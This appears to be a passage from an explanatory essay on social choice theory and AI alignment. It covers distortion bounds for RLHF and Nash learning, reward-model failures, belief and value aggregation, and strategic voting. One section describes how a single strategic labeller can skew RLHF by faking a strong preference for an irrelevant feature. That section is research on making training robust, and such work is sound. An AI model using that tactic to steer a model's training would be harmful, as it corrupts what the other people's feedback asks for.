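Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, a paper published at the NeurIPS conference, work out how much a rule can lose by seeing only comparisons. They use a measure from voting theory called distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the rule delivers}}$$

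A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the utility they could have had. If people always pick the state they prefer, the distortion of a majority vote has no upper limit. Suppose Ben, Chen and Eli value Y at 0.001 and Z at 0, while Ana and Dita value Z at 1 and Y at 0. Y wins by three votes to two, although Z's average utility is more than 600 times higher.

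With Bradley-Terry choices the loss has a limit, but no rule can remove it completely. In the population that Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, a small minority, a fraction $q$ of the people, values one special option at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and the rest at a tiny $\varepsilon$. We can choose $q$ so that the special option wins exactly half of its comparisons:

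$$q\left(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12\right) = (1-q)\left(\sigma(\beta\varepsilon) - \tfrac12\right) \approx (1-q)\,\frac{\beta\varepsilon}{4}$$

Every comparison is now a coin toss. A rule that sees one answer per person can only guess which option is special, and with many options it will nearly always guess wrong. The special option has average utility $q$ and each of the others has $(1-q)\varepsilon$, so the ratio is

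$$\frac{q}{(1-q)\varepsilon} \approx \frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The loss occurs because $\sigma$ flattens as the gap grows. One person with a gap of 1 therefore shifts the win rate less than ten people with gaps of 0.1 do together.

One rule reaches this limit exactly. Maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn developed in 1984, picks a lottery over options such that no other lottery would win more than half of the comparisons against it. If some option beats every rival, as X does, that option gets all the probability. In the three-person cycle each state gets a third. To see why this limits the loss, let $U$ be average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that the rate at which $a$ beats $b$ exceeds one half by at most

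$$\beta\big(L\,U(a) - \ell\,U(b)\big), \qquad L = \tfrac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}$$

The lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the best option, so $L\,U(\text{lottery}) - \ell\,U(\text{best})$ can't be negative. The best option is therefore at most $L/\ell$ times as good as the lottery, the same limit as before.

For the Borda count, their argument loses this factor twice. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, a preprint, improve the bound and prove the same one for the Copeland rule:

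| Rule | Distortion | At $\beta = 5$ | At $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule, with one answer per person | At least $L/\ell$ | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Maximal lotteries (2025) | Exactly $L/\ell$ | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Borda count (2025 bound) | At most $(L/\ell)^2$ | 6.4 | 25.0 |
| Borda count (2026 bound) | At most $2L/\ell$ | 5.1 | 10.0 |

The newer bound is better only when $\beta$ is above about 3.8. It can't be tightened much for large $\beta$, because the 2025 paper gives examples of populations in which the Borda count loses a factor of nearly $\beta$. Alipour and Goyal also show that counting only first choices does much worse, with a loss that can grow exponentially in $\beta$ if there are enough options.

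The bound for maximal lotteries was already tight under these assumptions. The preprint *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) gives a newer bound for the rule in a different problem, where people and options are points in a space and everyone wants the chosen option to be close. The total distance from people to any option the lottery might select is then at most $4+\sqrt{17}$, or about 8.1, times the total distance to the best option. This bound measures something different from the earlier one and does not replace it.

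All the bounds in the table assume that everyone has the same $\beta$, although choices alone can't distinguish a careful chooser from one with strong preferences. They also assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which is itself a way of comparing utilities across people.

### Is preference training a bad utilitarian?

The Borda bounds apply to RLHF only if there is no limit on how far training can move the model from the original one. In practice trainers limit this distance, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can then grow exponentially with $\beta$.

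Their example has three responses. Nearly everyone values $c$ at 1, $a$ at $1/\beta$ and $b$ at 0, but a tiny minority values only $b$. Almost all the comparisons in the data involve $c$, and both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to it. The minority's votes are just enough to make $b$ lose slightly less often than $a$, so $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$. This matters only if the model can't produce $c$, which scores highest of all. Suppose the original model almost never produces $c$, and training isn't allowed to change it enough to start. The choice is then effectively between $a$ and $b$, and the trained model produces $b$. With $\beta = 10$, a minority of about one person in 5,500 is enough, and $a$ is then about 550 times better than $b$ on average. If the trainers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently, the loss has no limit.

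Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It applies maximal lotteries to the language model itself, training it until no other permitted model would produce responses that people prefer more than half the time. Its distortion stays at $L/\ell$ regardless of how the trainers sample the pairs or how tightly they restrict the model.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICML 2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply that RLHF is a "decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the distribution of responses in the comparison data and the distribution that the original model produces. Let $B$ be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two distributions. If no response is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, $B$ is about 3. They prove that, for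 a representative range of restrictions on the model, distortion grows as $\beta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, so RLHF is within a constant factor of the best that any method could do.

These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. In the 2025 example, $c$ is tens of thousands of times as common in the data as $a$ or $b$, but the model hardly ever produces it. The 2025 paper left open what happens when data and model match. The reply covers that case, but also assumes that trainers clip the rewards to a fixed range. A company that asks annotators to compare its own model's recent responses is closer to the reply's reassuring case than one that reuses comparisons of another system's output.

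Public leaderboards have a similar weakness. Chatbot Arena has users vote between responses from two anonymous language models and ranks the models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model could therefore be up to about $\beta$ times less useful on average than another on the list. The gap has no limit under some ways of pairing the models, and Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

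### What training breaks, and what the repairs cost

The Borda count never ranks A below B if everyone prefers A, so a reward model that could give each response its own score wouldn't either. But a real reward model has to compute its scores from features of the responses, so that it can score responses that weren't in its training data. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model that adds up weighted features can rank B above A even when every voter prefers A. A 2026 preprint by Hollender and Kraiczy, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extends the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. It treats principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, so a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another can get the higher reward.

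Their simplest illustration has one voter and three responses with two features each: $a$ at (1, 0), $b$ at (0, 0) and $c$ at (−0.1, 0.1). Suppose the voter values a response at half its first feature plus its second, so $c$ is worth 0.05 and $b$ is worth 0. The squares of the model's two weights must sum to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve $a$, which differs from the others mainly in its first feature, so the best fit puts nearly all of the weight on that feature. This gives $c$ a score of about −0.09, which ranks it below $b$. With several voters, no such limit on the weights is necessary. The voters' disagreements have a similar effect, because large weights make the fit very bad for whichever voter disagrees.

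Hollender and Kraiczy propose repairing the data and keeping the training method. If the differences between paired responses point equally often in every direction and are all the same size, then under some further assumptions a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences again. Real responses are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Even with this repair, the trained model can contradict the majority's preferences, including when those preferences form a consistent ranking.

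Near-duplicates need a separate fix. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and these can change a fitted ranking just as the two variants of Z moved Z above Y. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues give a response less weight the more other responses are close to it. If Z and its two variants each get a third of the normal weight, Y moves narrowly back above Z. Halpern and colleagues note that someone then has to define the distance between responses, and so decide which ones count as the same answer.

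Maximal lotteries deal with cycles and with exact copies, although near-copies can still change the lottery. Their drawback is randomness, since in the three-person cycle the organisers would have to draw lots to choose the state that everyone lives in.

Other repairs collect more information. If people split evenly between Y and Z, one answer from each can't show whether nobody cares or half of them would be miserable whichever is chosen. That difference matters to a rule that gives priority to the worst off. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two answers from each person can be enough to tell, but only in models where people's preferences depend on known features of the options. The preprint *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead uses how long people take to answer. Its method recovers the population's average preference from anonymous answers,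 which a single Bradley-Terry fit can't do reliably when people differ. It assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so a cautious person's slow answers might look like weak preferences.

Trainers can also build a single system that responds differently to members of different groups, which may overlap, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) do in the preprint *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Given enough comparisons, the bound $L/\ell$ then holds within every group at once, and the loss nearly vanishes in a group whose members share a favourite. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure the outcome. Average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning.

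This works only if the system knows which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use, and can give different people different things. A company can do that when it recommends coffee, but the organisers can't put Ana in X and Eli in Y.

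## The order of the steps, strategic answers and who sets the rules

The organisers might still find a plan that all five evaluators want. Suppose the world is heading for Z, and somebody proposes a plan that would lead to either X or Y. Ana and Dita are 90% sure it would lead to X, and Eli is 90% sure it would lead to Y. On the corrected scores, Ana expects $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2$ from the plan, compared with 6 from Z. Dita expects 5.6 compared with 5, and Eli expects 6.4 compared with 6. Ben and Chen prefer both X and Y to Z, so everyone wants the plan.

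The Pareto principle requires the organisers to prefer the plan too. But Ana and Dita want it because they expect X, and Eli wants it because he expects Y. If the plan leads to Y, the mean score will fall from 5.6 to 5.0. If it leads to X, Eli's score will fall from 6 to 1.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The best-known example comes from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen can fight a duel to the death or call it off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Each therefore expects

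$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times (-5) = 0.10$$

from the duel, so both want to fight. But one of them will win and the other will die, so the total is $1 - 5 = -4$ whoever wins. They agree only because their opposite beliefs cancel out their opposite interests.

Mongin's own example has no obvious victim. A poor country could have a free bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and ideas to end a way of life they dislike. The others love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. Mongin argues that a shared preference is not in itself a reason for an observer to prefer the bridge. The observer has to look at people's reasons, and in this case the reasons contradict each other. He assumes that everyone is rational and reflective, so treating impaired judgement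 wouldn't solve the problem.

Spurious unanimity doesn't show that the plan is bad. Mongin thinks it leaves the observer with no conclusion either way. Gilboa and colleagues deny that the men's agreement justifies the duel, but they don't claim that society should forbid it.

### Averaging beliefs and values

The organisers could, like Brandl, average people's beliefs about the facts and combine their utilities separately. In the duel, this gives each man an even chance of winning and the two men a total utility of −4, so the organisers would overrule both men. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that such conflicts are unavoidable, and Mongin proved the same in 1995 for Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty.

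Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, sketch the proof for two people, A and B. As in Harsanyi's theorem, respecting every unanimous preference makes the overall value a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. Let $p_A(s)$ be the probability that A gives to circumstance $s$ and $v_A(x)$ the utility A gets from outcome $x$. Write $p$ and $v$ for society's probabilities and utilities. Apart from constants, getting $x$ in $s$ then has to contribute

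$$p(s)\,v(x) = w_A\, p_A(s)\, v_A(x) + w_B\, p_B(s)\, v_B(x)$$

On the right, A's and B's utilities count in the ratio $w_A p_A(s)$ to $w_B p_B(s)$. On the left, $v(x)$ is the same in every circumstance, so this ratio must be constant too. Because each person's probabilities add up to 1, $p_A$ and $p_B$ must be identical. So A and B can't disagree about the facts unless their values are the same or exact opposites.

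The duel shows what goes wrong when they do. The men's expected utilities add up to 0.20, although the real total is −4. For the outcome where the first man wins, the sum counts his gain of 1 at 85%, because he expected to win, and the other man's loss of 5 at only 15%, because he didn't expect to lose.

Giving up expected utility theory doesn't do much to resolve the conflict. Mongin and Pivato report that it remains for many weaker theories, and *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a new impossibility result for a more general class of preferences. Most proposals therefore weaken the Pareto principle.

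Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply it only when everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. This excludes the duel but still covers a coin toss. They prove that society's utilities must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities a weighted average of people's probabilities.

However, people can agree on probabilities because each knows only part of the truth. Mongin and Pivato give an example with three circumstances whose probabilities are 49%, 2% and 49%. Suppose Ana learns that the third hasn't occurred, and Ben learns that the first hasn't. A prospect would give both of them 100 in the first and third circumstances and nothing in the second. Each is now 96% sure of getting 100, so even under the restricted principle the organisers should endorse the prospect. But if Ana and Ben pooled what they know, they would realise that the second circumstance must have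 occurred and they would get nothing.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that combining values is an ethical problem and combining beliefs is a problem about evidence, so one theorem shouldn't settle both. To deal with values alone, they use gambles whose probabilities people nearly agree on, even if their other beliefs are very different. For example, people may disagree about tomorrow's temperature but all think there is about a one in ten chance that its sixth decimal digit is 7. If society respects unanimous preferences about such gambles, it should add up people's utilities, but this leaves open what it should believe. A separate theorem deals with beliefs, using choices between two outcomes that everybody ranks the same way.

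In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose counting unanimity only if a single belief could justify everybody's preference. No single belief could justify the duel to both men, because each needs his own chance of winning to be above 5/6. Nor could one justify the organisers' plan, since Dita needs the chance of X to be above 75% and Eli needs it to be below 1/6. But suppose a plan gives one person 20 and another −10, and each is 60% sure of being the one who gets 20. Each expects 8. Their agreement would count, because each would still expect 5 if they both thought the chances were even.

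If $p$ is the chance that the organisers' plan leads to X, the plan's expected mean score is $5 + 1.6p$, which exceeds Z's 5.6 when $p$ is above 37.5%. The organisers therefore need evidence about $p$, and the evaluators' unanimous support for the plan provides little. This is a good reason to ask people to score world states, whose descriptions already include the facts, and to ask experts which plan leads to which state.

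### Combining first or extrapolating first

Values raise a similar question of order. The organisers could work out what each person would say after reflection and then combine the results, or they could find what people already agree on and extrapolate from that. Stuart Armstrong argues for starting with agreement in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a short essay on Yudkowsky's proposal. He imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. We can predict little from their ideologies about how they treat their neighbours, more about how they vote, and a great deal about how they would redesign the universe. Each one's paradise would probably be hell for the others. Armstrong thinks that if extrapolation makes people more like the people they wish they were, their ideals will dominate, and agreement will become harder the further we extrapolate.

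Readers of the essay raised several objections:

- Extrapolation might weaken ideology. An AI would predict what it would actually be like to live in each person's paradise, and many people might lose interest once they saw it.
- People may behave alike because society pressures them to, without sharing values. Agreement on everyday conduct would then be a poor starting point.
- People who knew more might be better at compromising, which would make agreement easier after extrapolation. One reader cited a historical trend towards cooperation, though another replied that nothing guarantees an extrapolation will continue it.

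Our example gives some support to both sides. Suppose the organisers look for a state that nobody scores below 5. Before they correct anything, no state qualifies, because Dita gives Z only a 3. After they correct her scores, Z qualifies. But if Ana became more attached to her ideals on reflection and lowered Z to 3, it would no longer qualify.

Combining first also leaves it unclear what the organisers are extrapolating, because it replaces five people who can learn a fact and think again with an average of their scores. Even for beliefs, the result can depend on the order. Suppose Ana thinks a claim is 90% likely and Ben thinks it is 10% likely, and then they see evidence that is nine times as probable if the claim is true. Ana goes up to 99% and Ben to 50%, so their average is about 74%. If the organisers average first, they start from 50% and the evidence takes them to 90%. Pivato and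 Tchouante mention a geometric average as a solution, which gives 90% in either order. Values have no generally accepted rule of revision like the one for probabilities, so it's hard to say what would make the order irrelevant.

It seems best to correct for factual mistakes and the effects of fever before combining people's evaluations, because these corrections require little extrapolation and the people concerned can check them. Armstrong's argument is stronger against long extrapolations, which give people's abstract ideals more time to diverge.

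### Why people exaggerate

So far the organisers have assumed that people answer honestly. On the corrected scores, X has 33 points, Z 28 and Y 25. Chen and Eli both prefer Y to X. If each of them reports 10 for Y and 0 for the other two, the totals are 31 for Y, 26 for X and 17 for Z, so Y wins. Exaggerating works under the mean because every extra point changes the result, however extreme the score already is.

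The others can do the same. If all five give 10 to their favourite and 0 to everything else, X gets 30 points, Y gets 20 and Z gets none. X wins again, but the scores no longer measure how strongly anyone feels, which was the main reason to ask for them. Z also comes last, although it was ahead of Y when everyone scored honestly.

The median can prevent exaggeration when people are choosing a point on a line. Suppose the five evaluators have to set a tax rate, and their ideal rates are 10, 20, 25, 40 and 55%. The mean is 30% and the median is 25%. If the person who wants 55% asks for 100%, the mean rises to 39%, but the median doesn't move. He can move it only by asking for less than 25%, which would lower it. The person in the middle already has the rate he wants.

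This argument requires "single-peaked" preferences, meaning that each person has an ideal rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that if people report only their ideals, any rule that treats them alike and never rewards lying is a median of those ideals and some extra votes that the organisers fix in advance. For instance, adding four votes for 0% to the five people's ideals makes the median of all nine the lowest of the five ideals.

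World states rarely lie on a line like this. If people's preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. But Ana and Dita rank Y last, Ben and Chen rank Z last and Eli ranks X last, so their preferences aren't single-peaked however the three states are ordered.

The organisers also use the median in another way, choosing the state with the highest median score. Y wins with 7, although Ben prefers X. If Ben reports 0 for Y instead of 7, Y's median falls to 2. X and Z then tie at 6, and X wins the tie-break described earlier. Ana can't help him by lowering her score for Y, because her 2 is already below the median. Using the median therefore prevents some people from gaining by lying, but not everyone.

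No rule can do much better in general. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and people may rank them in any way, every rule that never rewards lying and doesn't use chance is a dictatorship.

### Strategic answers in AI training

AI developers face the same problem if the people who label responses care how the finished model behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one strategic labeller can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. The labeller pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, which pulls the model away from what the others want.

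They also prove that, with $k$ labellers, any method that never rewards lying achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility in the worst case. Such a method has to follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed options, and either can suit almost nobody. Their own method estimates how much each labeller values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Labellers then gain little by lying, provided that the model can adjust each feature independently. Adjusting features this way is close to setting several tax rates separately, and the method wouldn't help the organisers, who have to choose whole states.

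Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prevent people from exaggerating the strength of their preferences by asking only which answer they prefer for each question the AI will face. As long as an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to be chosen, nobody gains by voting against their own preference. This assumes that people value answers by adding up weighted features.

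One such rule is equivalent to a random dictatorship, which picks a person by lottery and does what that person wants. In our example it would choose X with probability 60% and Y with probability 40%. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's answer matters only if the lottery picks them. But the expected mean score is 5.96, compared with 6.6 for always choosing X. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the proportional loss can be arbitrarily large when a few people care enormously about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. They didn't find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems or language models' responses, so the losses there were moderate.

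They also show that ordinary RLHF, which pools answers without recording who gave them, has the same effect as asking a randomly chosen labeller each question. If a labeller's honest answer is always the response they prefer, they have no reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues reached a seemingly conflicting result because they studied methods that estimate each labeller's utilities from less consistent answers. These estimates reflect how strongly labellers prefer a response, and labellers can exaggerate this.

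### Having opponents classed as impaired

Eli can cheat more effectively by discrediting Ana's scores than by exaggerating his own. X leads Y by 8 points. If Eli reports 0 for X and 10 for Y, he cuts the lead by 4. If he persuades the organisers that Ana is impaired and they exclude her, he cuts it by 8, and X and Y tie. If he persuades them that her illness reversed her preferences and they swap her X and Y scores, he cuts it by 16 and Y wins. Neither the median nor a limit on the scale protects Ana from either tactic.

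People can also misuse claims about their own impairment. Suppose the organisers publish everyone's scores, and Eli then says he had a fever and asks to answer again. He now knows exactly which answers would help Y.

As precautions, the organisers could fix the tests for impairment before anyone answers, apply them to everybody, and keep the assessors from seeing the scores. Anyone who confirms or repairs their own evaluation should do so before learning how the others answered. But people can still be strategic about the tests. A group whose opponents have less schooling might propose an education test and sincerely believe it is neutral. This is a further, practical objection to weighting people by competence.

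### Choosing the rule by vote

Somebody has to choose the tests, the scale and the averaging rule. If the evaluators vote on these, they need a rule for counting the votes, and then a rule for choosing that rule.

In our example the evaluators can work out that the mean selects X, the median Y, and the geometric mean and the minimum Z. If they care only about the outcome, each person will score a rule exactly as they score the state it selects. Ana, for instance, will give the mean 10 and the median 2. Combining these scores by the mean therefore selects the mean, and combining them by the median selects the median. Combining them by the geometric mean or the minimum results in Z. So whoever chooses how to combine the scores for the rules also chooses the state.

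In 2000, the economist Semih Koray called a rule self-selective if it selects itself when people use it to choose among several rules, including itself. This seems a reasonable requirement, since it would be awkward to use a rule that selects a different one.

The Borda count can fail this test. In an earlier example it selected Y, although three of the five people put X first and majority voting selected X. If these people use the Borda count to choose between the two rules, it selects the rule that more of them prefer, because there are only two options. The three people who put X first prefer majority voting, so the Borda count selects majority voting rather than itself.

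Koray proved that, among ranking-based rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimity, only dictatorships always select themselves. This test is much easier to pass with comparable scores. Each of our four averaging rules gives a state a number that depends only on people's scores for that state, and picks the state with the highest number, so a rival rule can never lead to a state with a higher one. Self-selection therefore can't end the regress, because it excludes every acceptable ranking-based rule and doesn't help us choose between the mean and the median.

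Unanimity about the rule may not help either, because it can be spurious. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters deciding whether to require a two-thirds majority for an amendment. Some want the amendment and the rest oppose it, but everyone believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side, so they all expect to win and support the requirement.

People could instead choose the rule before they know which state it would favour. This removes the temptation to pick a rule for its result, but it doesn't guarantee agreement, since Harsanyi and Rawls both reasoned this way and reached different rules.

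In practice, the regress stops when people accept some procedure without demanding another to justify it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that every legal system rests on an ultimate rule of this kind, which exists because officials follow it. That explains how a procedure can have authority, but an accepted procedure may still be bad, since slave-owning states had accepted procedures too.

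How much a legitimate procedure can settle depends on why evaluations count. If they count as claims, people are owed a fair say, and a procedure that provides it may be all they can reasonably demand. If they count as evidence, a fair procedure doesn't show that the mean is closer to the truth than the median. In both cases, someone has to decide who takes part before the participants can vote on anything. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that companies already make such choices when they recruit labellers, whether or not they notice, but the paper leaves open who should make them.

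A first choice does less harm if people can revise it. One reader of Armstrong's essay suggested that an AI could avoid the search for agreement by serving each community's extrapolated wishes separately. Another objected that this would fix the division into communities permanently, even if people later learned something that made them want to escape it. The organisers could require a review of their rule after ten years, but a review will be of little use if the chosen state can't be undone.
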